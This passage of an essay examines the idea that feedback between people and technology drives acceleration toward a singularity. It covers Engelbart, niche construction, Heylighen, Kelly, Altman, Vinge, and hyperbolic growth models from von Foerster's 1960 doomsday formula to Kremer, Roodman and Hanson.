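The American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, wanted to change the human half of the cycle deliberately. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) argued that lack of intelligence rarely limits people's work on hard problems. People solve such problems using artifacts, language, methods and training, and he proposed treating the person and these aids as one system. He called it H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. He expected an improvement in any part to set off a chain of improvements in the others.

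His example was an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any passage from an old draft. Engelbart reasoned that easy copying would let a writer put down thoughts in any order and sort them out later. The writer could then keep more complicated records and use them to attempt more complicated procedures. These procedures might in turn use abilities that had been idle. Without deliberate research, Engelbart thought, such changes would come slowly. Manufacturers would offer slightly different equipment, people would change their ways a little, and these changes would only gradually "create markets for more radical versions of the equipment".

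To speed this up, Engelbart proposed to begin with tools for computer programmers. His researchers needed to write programs, so each improvement would help them make the next one. He called this a "positive-feedback (or regenerative) possibility" and later used the name bootstrapping. He described it a few years before Good published the argument for an intelligence explosion. The two loops have the same form, but in Good's the machine improves itself, while in Engelbart's a team of people improves together with its tools.

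The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Vision for Humanity* uses the car to explain what Engelbart meant by the co-evolution of a "Tool System" and a "Human System". Cars brought speed limits, driving licences, new words, highway police and suburbs, and drivers' needs led to rear-view mirrors, motorways and automatic gearboxes. According to the institute, Engelbart thought the human side was much harder to change than the tools and was the greatest limit on the system as a whole.

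What happened to his inventions supports him on this point. People outside his laboratory adopted the mouse, which takes a few minutes to learn, but almost none of them adopted the five-key keyset, which his team used with the other hand and which takes a lot of practice. The institute describes his strategy as very effective, and the laboratory's output in the 1960s was remarkable. But its feedback loop had always depended on outside money and on people willing to stay, and in the 1970s the laboratory lost much of its funding and several of its engineers left for Xerox.

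### Niche construction and technogenesis

Biologists use the term niche construction for cases in which organisms change the surroundings to which natural selection then adapts them. John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman developed the theory at length in *Niche Construction* (2003), starting from equations by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In the older picture, organisms O respond to their environment E, while the environment changes for reasons of its own:

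O′ = f(O, E)

E′ = g(E)

Lewontin replaced the second equation with E′ = g(O, E), because beavers make ponds and earthworms make soil.

Milk provides a human example. Most people lose much of their ability to digest milk sugar after childhood. Where farmers kept cattle and drank the milk, adults who retained this ability had an advantage, at least in hard times, and the genes for it became common over thousands of years. People also solved the problem much more quickly by turning the milk into cheese and yoghurt, which usually contain less of the sugar. The human cycle can move much faster than the beaver's, perhaps because people can change their habits within a lifetime, whereas genetic change takes many generations.

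Niche construction is good evidence that living things and their surroundings shape each other, but not that the process accelerates. Depending on f and g, Lewontin's equations may produce a stable balance, repeating cycles or runaway change, and beavers have built dams for a very long time without setting off accelerating change. The feedback reading also requires that each round make the next one easier, and support for that premise has to come from human culture.

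The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles applies a similar idea to media. In *How We Think* (2012), she calls the joint evolution of people and their technologies "technogenesis." She argues that young people who grow up with several fast-moving streams of information become good at switching between them, but may find it harder to stay with one long text. Their habits then influence what designers make for them. Hayles does not call this progress. People may adapt well to their surroundings without becoming wiser or more inventive, so technogenesis, like niche construction, supports the idea that people and technology change each other more strongly than the idea that this change accelerates.

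*Contemplating Singularity* (2009), a National Humanities Center essay on Hayles's earlier books, reports that she thinks people and machines may someday interpenetrate. However, she rejects as unproven the claim that the universe is fundamentally digital. According to the essay, that claim is important to the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others who expect a posthuman singularity. Hayles's doubt is reasonable, but it does not refute Chalmers's argument, which requires only that the brain be a kind of machine.

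### Heylighen's global brain

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Francis Heylighen argues that competition favours whoever can do more with less, a trend he calls ephemeralization, following the designer Buckminster Fuller. In his account, change accelerates because this trend reinforces itself. More efficient institutions and machines let people develop, test and share ideas with less effort, and leave them more time for research.

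He supports this with estimates of how fast people could send information over long distances. A letter carried on horseback for a month conveyed about 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph managed about 3, the first links between computers in the 1960s about 300, and the best optical cables of the 2000s billions. By these figures, the rate doubled roughly every eighteen years between the early telegraph and the first computer links, and roughly every two years after that. The feedback reading predicts this kind of shortening interval. The comparison overstates recent gains, though, because the telegraph figure is the speed of one operator's hand and the cable figure is a capacity that thousands of users share.

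Ephemeralization is at best an average over many technologies, since it has continued in communication but stalled in the speed of travel. Heylighen's figures show travel speeding up too. Magellan's ships took more than two years to circle the globe, Jules Verne's hero took 80 days, an aeroplane in 1945 took two weeks, and supersonic planes need less than a day. But British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003 without replacing it, and airline passengers now fly more slowly than a few could in the 1970s.

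Heylighen expects the acceleration to produce a "global brain", a network of people and computers that think better together than any could alone. It would rely heavily on stigmergy, in which agents cooperate without planning to, because each responds to traces others have left in a shared environment. Ants do this when they follow and strengthen one another's scent trails. On the web, a search engine can learn from the links people click, and an unfinished article can prompt a stranger to add a paragraph. Heylighen also fits a growth model that reaches a singularity around 2040, which makes him one of the few supporters of the feedback reading to offer a date.

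In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, Heylighen argues against the loss-of-control reading. He claims that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the world through senses and movement, so a program that improves itself inside a closed system cannot become superhuman. In his view, superhuman intelligence can arise only if it is distributed across a network that includes people, computers and other technologies.

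This claim is the boldest in the feedback tradition, and it is only partly convincing. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and overtook the strongest chess program of the time. Heylighen could reply that the rules of chess completely describe the chess world, whereas nobody has a complete description of a factory or a hospital. The reply is fair, but an AI system does not have to be isolated. If it can run experiments, use the internet or control machines, it has the interaction that the argument requires. Heylighen's premises therefore rule out an isolated superintelligence, but they don't show that the network must always include people.

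### A plural intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, update the distributed view. They reject the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence and describe earlier intelligence explosions as new ways of thinking together. Language let each generation build on the last. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored the results in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy as a whole, so the system was, in the paper's sense, more intelligent than the scribe.

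Evans and colleagues draw their newest evidence from AI reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They report that in models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, these steps resemble a debate in which different perspectives question and correct one another. Researchers deliberately prompted and strengthened this pattern, and found that it helps explain why the models do well on hard problems. Base models also became more conversational when training rewarded them only for correct answers. Evans and colleagues conclude that good reasoning is a social process even within a single mind.

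They expect the next explosion to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. One trillion agents would be about 125 for every person, and they accept that most of the minds involved will be non-biological. They insist that "humans remain in the loop" and want institutions in which people and agents check one another, much as courts and legislatures do.

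The finding about debates inside models gives this conclusion only limited support. It suggests that reasoning benefits from several perspectives, but a single model supplied all of them. If one model can do this, and agents can copy themselves and divide up the work, then a plural intelligence explosion might need few people or none. Evans and colleagues make a good case against the idea of a single colossal mind, but their case for human participation is mostly a recommendation about how to build institutions.

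### Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near

Many people expect the cycle to reach its climax within their own lifetimes, even though it may have been running for thousands of years. Kevin Kelly attributes this expectation to an illusion created by exponential growth. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he first posted about twenty years ago, he points out that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it. The table shows this for a technology that doubles every ten years, starting from a level of 1 in 1800.

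| Observer's year | Level in that year | Level 50 years earlier, as a share of the observer's | Level 50 years later, as a multiple of the observer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1 | 3 per cent | 32 |
| 1900 | 1,024 | 3 per cent | 32 |
| 2000 | 1,048,576 | 3 per cent | 32 |

To all three observers, the past looks almost flat and the future almost vertical. Where the curve looks steep depends on where the chart ends. On a chart that ends in 2030, the curve in 2000 is at an eighth of its final height. If the chart continues to 2060, the curve in 2030 is at an eighth of its final height, and 2030 looks as ordinary as 2000 did on the first chart. Kelly therefore calls the singularity "a traveling mirage".

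As Kelly says, the argument holds only "as long as you are in exponential growth". Under hyperbolic growth, observers at different dates would measure different doubling times. In the earlier example, the next doubling takes ten years for an observer at the start but two and a half for one in year 15. They could use the difference to estimate the date. Kelly shows that steepness alone is no evidence of an approaching singularity, but he doesn't show that growth is exponential.

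Kelly also applies the argument to a chart by Kurzweil, on which the gaps between major events in history shrink steadily towards the present. Both scales are logarithmic, and time runs backwards from the date of the chart. Kelly mistakes the chart's straight line for exponential growth. If each gap is proportional to the time left before the zero point, the rate of events becomes infinite there. His suspicion of the chart is still justified, because its zero point is the present and people tend to remember more milestones from recent times. Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the same chart in 1800. For events many thousands of years old, counting back from 1800 instead of 2000 makes hardly any difference. Franklin's line would have pointed to his own time just as convincingly, provided he filled in the last stretch with inventions from his own century.

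Kelly's other argument, which he considers more important, is that a society cannot notice a change of level while it is happening, just as the first people to speak did not realise that they were inventing language. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every point on the curve is alike, since there would then be no change of level to miss. The claim also seems too strong as history. The American historian Henry Adams wrote that the dynamos at the Paris exhibition of 1900 left his "historical neck broken" when most American homes still had no electricity.

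Sam Altman describes a curve like Kelly's in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" and that "the singularity happens bit by bit". In his example, people are amazed that a machine can write a good paragraph, soon wonder when it will write a good novel, and then take both for granted. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear but thinks people can adapt to almost anything.

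But the same essay opens by announcing that humanity is "past the event horizon", an image of no return that better suits the loss-of-control reading. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reports that people hotly debated this claim on social media when Altman published it in June 2025. The gradual change he describes also comes partly from machines. Altman calls AI that speeds up AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and he looks forward to robots that could run the whole supply chain for building more robots. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 he was already thinking about what comes after superintelligence.

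In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Altman has an obvious interest in reassuring people, since his company is building the technology. A smooth curve also does not guarantee safety, since the early spread of an epidemic is a smooth exponential too.

Other supporters of the feedback reading are less confident than Altman that people will keep up. Veitas and Weinbaum think people already can't understand their surroundings as fast as they change, so governments and companies act on outdated models and make those surroundings even less stable. The slow reorganisation of factories and offices fits their view better than Altman's.

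### The claim that it has already happened

The statistician Cosma Shalizi offered the most sceptical version of the feedback reading in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*. He proposed that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. That period brought unpredictable technical growth, a complete change in how people lived and thought, and the collapse of old limits on distance. It also had vast inhuman systems for processing information, which Shalizi identified as markets and bureaucracies.

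The science fiction writer Terry Bisson made a similar case through the life of his mother, who grew up in a small town in Kentucky. In Bisson's account, the nearest city was thirty miles away, an overnight trip by steamboat that the family made once a year. After his uncle bought a Ford, the trip took an hour, and Bisson notes that it still does. During her life his mother heard the singer Caruso on a record, President Roosevelt on the radio and her family on the telephone, and she flew to New York in three hours for her son's wedding. Bisson thinks that nothing since has changed daily life as much. He sees the moon rocket as a refinement of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and the internet as a descendant of the telephone and the television.

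Bisson draws this history as an S-curve that began with print about 500 years ago, rose steeply around 1900 and is now flattening. This matches one of Sandberg's nine meanings of the singularity, the inflexion point. Some economic evidence supports Bisson. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon found that American productivity, after allowing for labour and capital, grew about three times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as in the four decades that followed.

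Gordon's figures end before the recent advances in AI, and Bisson's view that computers "will never tell us anything that we haven't told them to tell us" is outdated. Nobody told AlphaZero which moves to prefer, and grandmasters have since studied its games for new ideas. If machines can contribute discoveries, one of Bisson's reasons for expecting the curve to stay flat no longer holds. It is harder to dismiss his historical evidence that positive feedback between people and technology can transform daily life within one lifetime and then, in some respects, slow down.

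### Vinge's case for amplifying people

Vinge himself hoped for something close to the feedback reading. In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) returned to the idea of linking people closely to computers, which he called intelligence amplification. He treated it as the best chance of keeping some control.

Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, from a soft takeoff, which would take years and whose beginning and end people might disagree about. He compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake and found it very difficult to be optimistic about one, but he saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff.

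Amplification appealed to Vinge partly because thousands of researchers were already working on it, including many who never thought about the singularity. It might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway, and the internet might let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow what was happening and give advice. He conceded that this might not slow the transition at all. It would only let people give some thought to events as they happened.

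Vinge's friend Mike Gannis thought amplifying human intelligence was more dangerous than AI. In Vinge's paraphrase, people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" from their evolution, whereas designers could make machines less destructive from the start. Vinge accepted this as a real danger. He recommended encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military work, and spreading the benefits as widely as possible. He added that humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom, a view similar to Heylighen's.

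Vinge also suggested that the singularity might fail to happen if the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same small amount to what programs can do, and eventually software would not be good enough to help design radically better hardware. The feedback would weaken because software could not make good use of better hardware, just as factory owners had trouble making good use of electric motors.

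Vinge conceded only part of the feedback reading. He disagreed with Engelbart's successors far more about the outcome than about how it would come about. A soft takeoff still ends in minds beyond the human level, and people who did not amplify themselves might have as little say afterwards as they would after a hard takeoff.

### Whether the reading predicts anything

The theory that people and technology change each other may explain too much, because it covers farming, cars and chatbots alike. Kelly, Bisson and Heylighen all describe this feedback, but Kelly sees an endless exponential curve, Bisson an S-curve, and Heylighen a hyperbola with a date near 2040. All three could keep the theory even if the curve turned out differently. Supporters can also find feedback in almost any period by choosing which changes to count as adaptation. Mutual feedback on its own is therefore almost no help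 in predicting the date or even the shape of future change.

The feedback view does better on a narrower question. If people change more slowly than technology, then a technology that requires them to reorganise their work should produce most of its benefits only after they have done so. This prediction would have been wrong if factory owners had obtained the full gains from electricity as soon as they bought a motor, but they did not. David drew the parallel with computers in 1990, when economists were still puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, and productivity growth picked up about five years later. He had not given a date, so this was a modest success, but it shows that the view can be tested.

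Heylighen's claim is also falsifiable. It would be false if a system with no access to people or the physical world became superhuman at science in general. The feedback reading is more informative when its supporters make falsifiable claims like this one than when they say that the singularity has always been happening.

### Whether the cycle could continue without people

The more serious objection accepts the whole history. Technology has needed people so far, but for most of history there was no alternative, because a plough cannot design a better plough. The earlier equations can express the objection with one more term:

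T′ = aH + cT

Here c is the contribution that technology makes to its own improvement without further human help. When c is zero, the rate of improvement depends on people. When c is positive, technology grows exponentially even if human capacity stays fixed, and the human term eventually makes little difference.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) describes how a machine might run the cycle by itself. The machine forms a better model of its environment, acts more effectively, changes the environment to suit its goals, and so gains access to new knowledge, which improves the model again. Veitas and Weinbaum describe almost the same loop for farmers, but Erden's version involves no people. Erden compares changing the environment to human tool-making and to the ways other organisms alter their surroundings.

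Erden does not think that present AI methods can sustain the loop, mainly because a neural network tends to lose old knowledge when it learns something new. He expects different designs to overcome this. He also argues that people could understand such designs well enough to choose how closely to supervise them, so removing people from the cycle would be optional. But people would have to make that choice under the competition Vinge describes, in which a company that waits for human approval at every step may lose to one that does not.

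Engelbart saw that people easily confuse augmentation with automation, and in *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2003) he found it useful to contrast the two when explaining his work. The difference is easy to state for a single tool, since a word processor helps a writer and an automatic report generator replaces one. It is harder to maintain across an economy, because the same AI system can do either, and its users may move from one to the other without ever deciding to.

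That two things have long shaped each other is weak evidence that both will remain necessary. People and horses also shaped each other for thousands of years, through breeding, roads, farms and cavalry. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million in 1960, after engines had replaced them in most of their work.

The best reply is that people do more in the cycle than horses did. People adapt to tools, as horses in a sense adapted to harnesses, but they also build the tools and supply the wants that lead anyone to build them. If research were automated, people would no longer build the tools but would still supply the wants. Altman relies on a similar idea when he writes that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and will go on making things for one another. The cycle might therefore still need people as customers after it no longer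 needs them as inventors. Customers have some influence because they can refuse to buy, but they do not need to understand what they are buying or help design what replaces it.

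## Does the feedback lead to a date?

In the simplest model of the feedback, T′ = aH and H′ = bT, where T is technology and H is people. Both settle into exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. But the model assumes that an inventor adds the same amount to technology whether the existing tools are ploughs or computers. If inventors instead build on earlier inventions, people and technology multiply each other's effects, and growth can reach infinity on a definite date, even without a machine that improves itself.

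### How the cycle can produce a hyperbola

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) built a model of this kind for world population by combining two existing ideas. One is that more people have more ideas, and any number of people can use an idea at once. The other comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that the food supply limits population. When people learn to grow more food, more of their children survive, until everyone is about as poor as before.

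Heylighen gives a similar model in two equations, which he takes from Andrey Korotayev and colleagues:

N′ = a(bT − N)N

T′ = cNT

Here N is the number of people, T is the level of technology, bT is the number of people that this technology can support, and a, b and c are constants. In the first equation, the population grows until N reaches bT, when there is no more food to spare. In the second, technology grows at a rate proportional to both the number of people and its own level. The hyperbola follows in four steps.

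1. If the population keeps up with the food supply, N stays close to bT, so people and technology grow by the same percentage each year.
2. By the second equation, that percentage is cN.
3. So N′ = cN × N = cN², and growth goes with the square of the population.
4. Under this rule, 1/N falls by the same amount every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite.

The time left, in years, equals one divided by the current annual growth rate. A population growing by 0.1 per cent a year has 1,000 years left. Once it has doubled, it is growing by 0.2 per cent a year and has 500 years left.

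Whether there is a date depends on how strong the feedback is. In the equation T′ = cN^λT^θ, λ measures how much extra people (N) help and θ how much existing technology (T) helps. If N is proportional to T, there is a finite date only when λ and θ add up to more than 1. In Heylighen's equations both are 1, so their sum is well above the threshold. But if inventors duplicate one another's work and the easy discoveries run out, λ might be 0.5 and θ 0.4. Each doubling would then take longer than the last, and there would be no finite date.

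The model also unrealistically places no upper limit on the population growth rate, a(bT − N). If technology got far enough ahead, people in the model would have children at whatever speed was needed to catch up.

According to Heylighen, the equations explain over 99 per cent of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962. Other steeply rising curves could also score well on this measure, because the largest population figures influence it most and they all come from the last century or two.

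### Von Foerster's doomsday

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, found the same kind of curve more than thirty years before Kremer. He and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science* in November 1960.

Von Foerster and his colleagues began with biology's usual assumption that crowding slows growth because organisms compete for food. This assumption works for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. But they argued that people can talk to one another and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be a stronger player. So they let growth per person rise with the size of the population, and tested the idea against world history.

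They found 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958, after discarding those that seemed to copy one another. The curve that fitted best was:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7 per cent on average. Because the exponent 0.99 is so close to 1, growth is almost exactly proportional to the square of the population, as in the derivation above, and the population doubles each time the remaining period halves. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that under the formula, the population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

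Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the population figures of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, but it places the first solitary human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

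The exact day was probably a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who pointed out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date, 2026.87, does fall at about that time of year. But von Foerster and his colleagues gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032. This margin covered only the scatter of past estimates around the curve, and did not include the chance that the population would stop following the curve.

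The historian Alan MacEachern told Newsweek that he doubts von Foerster and his two colleagues really believed humanity would end on that day. Their subtitle gave the date only on the condition that population "grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". But they took the trend seriously, and thought technology would keep producing enough food, so that people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. In an essay reprinted in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), MacEachern recounts that mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" in letters to *Science*, and that the three replied with spirited defences.

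Von Foerster and his colleagues also proposed stabilizing the population. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, people would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family. They imagined a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. They mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one possible way to reduce births.

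The date has now passed. On that day, Gibbs reported a population of more than 8 billion and growing concern in many countries about low birth rates. The margin of error extends several more years, but the population is growing far too slowly for the prediction to come true in that time. Mediafax's *Sfârșitul lumii, calculat pentru vineri, 13 noiembrie 2026* (2026) puts annual growth below 1 per cent by 2020. By the shortcut above, a hyperbola growing that slowly would still be a century or more from the date when it becomes infinite.

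### When the population left the curve

The table compares the formula's values at the start of each year with the actual population. The actual figures up to 2011 come from RPI's *Human Population* (2018), a set of university lecture notes. The figure for 2025 comes from the researcher Ilya Nikitin, in an interview relayed by enikos.gr.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Actual yearly growth since the row above | Formula's yearly growth since the row above |
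|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | | |
| 1976 | 4 | 3.7 | 1.8 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| 1988 | 5 | 4.8 | 1.9 per cent | 2.2 per cent |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.6 | 1.7 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| 2011 | 7 | 11.6 | 1.3 per cent | 4.8 per cent |
| 2025 | 8.2 | 96 | 1.1 per cent | 16 per cent |

By the end of 2025, the formula gives more than 200 billion.

Writers disagree about when the formula failed, partly because they measure different things. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963 and then began to decline, whereas under the formula it should have kept rising. Actual growth fell below the formula's rate in about the mid-1970s, roughly when Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Doch kein Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026* says the trend stopped fitting. But the population was above the formula's curve in 1960 and had moved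 slightly further above it by the mid-1970s, so the curve did not overtake it until about 1993, the date MacEachern gives.

This delay misled people on both sides. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts that the statistician Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that events would discredit the forecast in record time. The formula then gave good figures for thirty years. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was indeed ahead of schedule that year, but it was already growing too slowly to stay ahead. Anyone who compared growth rates instead of totals would have seen the problem more than a decade before the population dropped below the curve.

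### Choice or a physical limit

Population growth cannot stay hyperbolic forever. Early critics pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, a rate the formula reaches in 2025. A more realistic limit is eight children per woman, all surviving to have families of their own, which would quadruple the population each generation. With generations of 28 years, that is growth of about 5 per cent a year, which the formula passes in about 2007. So biology would have ended the hyperbolic growth by roughly then, whatever people wanted.

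In fact, growth began to slow more than forty years earlier, when it was less than half that rate. The main cause was that people had fewer children, not that food was generally short. Heylighen notes that the real price of food fell by about 75 per cent over half a century. IBTimes UK attributes the fall in births to easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the growth of cities. Cohen told Newsweek that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Governments sometimes used coercion, most notably in China, but births also fell steeply in many countries where the state left the decision to families.

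Heylighen explains the change as a shift from r-selection, which favours having many offspring quickly, to K-selection, which favours longer lives and more investment in each child. This is doubtful as an account of natural selection, which usually takes many generations, because births fell within one or two. It makes more sense as a claim that people respond flexibly to safer lives.

So technology changed people in a way that weakened the feedback. For most of history, if Malthus was right, better technology meant more surviving children. In the twentieth century, it increasingly came with smaller families. Once N stops following bT and settles at a fixed number, the equation T′ = cNT gives only exponential growth. It then no longer gives a date, even though people still invent things and technology still builds on itself.

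The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, close to the target that von Foerster and his colleagues set, although nobody built a worldwide peoplo-stat. The population is still growing because people live longer and earlier generations had many children, who are now young adults. IBTimes UK reports that the United Nations projects the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

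### From people to output

Few people ever expected the population to become infinite, but the same argument applies to the economy. While most people lived near subsistence, world output grew roughly in proportion to population, so if population followed a hyperbola, output did too. Output could have stayed on that curve after population left it if wealth had kept speeding up invention in some way other than through population growth.

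Kremer found that over most of history the population's growth rate was proportional to its size, as the model requires. He also tested the model on five regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age: the joined continents of Africa, Asia and Europe, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology, with Africa, Asia and Europe first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve to guesses about ancient populations. But there are only five cases, and larger regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which may explain part of the effect Kremer attributed to population.

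In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks that could speed up or slow growth. Because of the shocks, the model gives a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. Roodman did not expect output to become infinite, but he took the result as a sign that the economy is unstable in the long run. When he added natural resources that production can use up, the modeled economy could collapse as well as explode.

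Recent growth gives little support to a date like 2047. World output has been growing by about 3 per cent a year, which on a simple hyperbola leaves about 33 years and puts the date in the late 2050s. But output was also growing by about 3 per cent in the 1990s, when the same calculation would have given the late 2020s. As long as growth stays at 3 per cent, the date remains about 33 years away. A few slow decades could be one of the random shocks in Roodman's model, so they don't refute it, but each further decade without acceleration makes that explanation less plausible.

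### One smooth curve or a few jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel questioned whether output had followed a hyperbola. He argued that the early data are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from long periods of slow growth interrupted by a few separate jumps, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. If each jump had its own causes, the past gives much less reason to expect another.

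The history of the data supports him. DeLong (1998) estimated world output over a very long period using Kremer's population figures. Kremer had taken his figures from 10,000 BC onwards from a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (Hanson 2000). DeLong then filled gaps in income per person using a relation between income and population growth that seemed to hold from roughly 1850 to 1950. Where he did this, any acceleration in the population estimates also produces an acceleration in income. The economist Angus Maddison's data are not fully independent either. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, found that Maddison also drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500.

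Von Foerster's formula fits those figures much less well than it fitted his own. It gives about 95 million people for the year 1, where DeLong has 170 million, and about 187 million for the year 1000, where DeLong has 265 million. DeLong's figures don't accelerate steadily either. They grow by about 0.12 per cent a year between 1000 BC and the year 1, from 50 million to 170 million, but by only about 0.04 per cent a year over the next thousand years. On a hyperbola, the growth rate should have risen with the population.

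In the RPI lecture notes, a curve that grows exponentially until 1700 and hyperbolically afterwards also fits the record since 10,000 BC. This suggests that the evidence for a hyperbola comes mostly from the last few centuries, when many other things were changing too, though it does not show that the early growth was exponential.

Hanson divides the same history into three exponential modes, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. In his fit, each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied world output by a few hundred. He tentatively inferred that another mode might appear within a century, with the economy doubling in a matter of days. This inference depends on only two transitions, which provide very little evidence about when a third might come or how large it might be.

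Over a long enough period, Hanson's modes look much like a hyperbola, since the growth rate increases almost as much as output does. If modes like these continued forever, each would last about a hundredth as long as the one before, and infinitely many would fit into a finite time. But in Hanson's account growth can hold steady for generations and then jump, whereas on a hyperbola it keeps speeding up, so people can see the date approaching. The last few decades fit Hanson's account better, but if it is right, the current growth rate is almost useless for predicting the next jump.

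### Whether AI could restore the feedback

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander linked the end of hyperbolic population growth to the end of economic acceleration. He called the argument very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano. Alexander observed that the world economy's doubling time had been shrinking for most of history, on a trend that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but stopped shrinking around 1960.

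His explanation is that the economy lost its main way of turning wealth into researchers. Previously, more wealth meant more food, which supported more people, and some of those people made discoveries that produced more wealth. In the industrial age, wealth increasingly went into machines instead. A tractor can do the work of many farmers, but Alexander points out that "tractors can't invent things". Rich societies could still send more people to college, but this increased the number of researchers more slowly than the old cycle would have.

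AI could restore the link if it could do research. Suppose the human population is fixed and society spends a constant share of its output on AI researchers. If output rises in proportion to technology T, so does the number of AI researchers R. Replacing N with R in the equation for technology gives T′ = cRT, so the growth rate T′ is again proportional to T². Alexander notes that the AI researchers would not need to be much smarter than people, as long as more money could buy more of them. He also expects that some other bottleneck would eventually stop the growth, though not necessarily before things had become very strange.

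The explanation's date of 1960 fits population better than it fits research. Families in the countries that produced most inventions had begun to shrink long before then, as Alexander recognises, yet the world economy continued to speed up. After 1960, governments and companies hired more researchers, so their number still grew much faster than the population, but economic growth did not accelerate. The link between the amount of research and what it achieves must therefore have weakened too, as the falling yield of research on computer chips shows. Alexander also mentions this, as the loss of the easy discoveries. More AI researchers would help only if their numbers rose fast enough to make up for the falling yield, which depends on the returns to AI research.

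This objection does not refute the general idea that hyperbolic growth is possible when the number of discoverers grows along with the results of their discoveries. People seem to have met this condition, at least roughly, for a long time. They no longer do, but AI systems might meet it.

### What follows for each reading

Feedback between people and technology can lead to a date if their effects multiply each other and the combined effect is strong enough, so supporters of the feedback reading cannot assume that there is none. Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near assumes exponential growth and fits the decades since 1960 better than the centuries before. Von Foerster's failed prediction, however, supports the reading's central idea. He treated people as a quantity that technology increases, but they also changed their minds about how many children they wanted, and that removed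 the date.

The feedback reading is harder to defend when it includes a date. Heylighen suggested that hyperbolic growth had moved from the number of people to "human potential", as better health and education made each person more inventive, and he proposed productivity as a measure of it. By that measure, the slowdown that Gordon found in the United States is evidence against his suggestion. Heylighen also lists other forecasts, including 2045 from Kurzweil and 2052, give or take ten years, from Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette. These dates are close to Roodman's 2047, but several of the forecasts use the same long record of population and output, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

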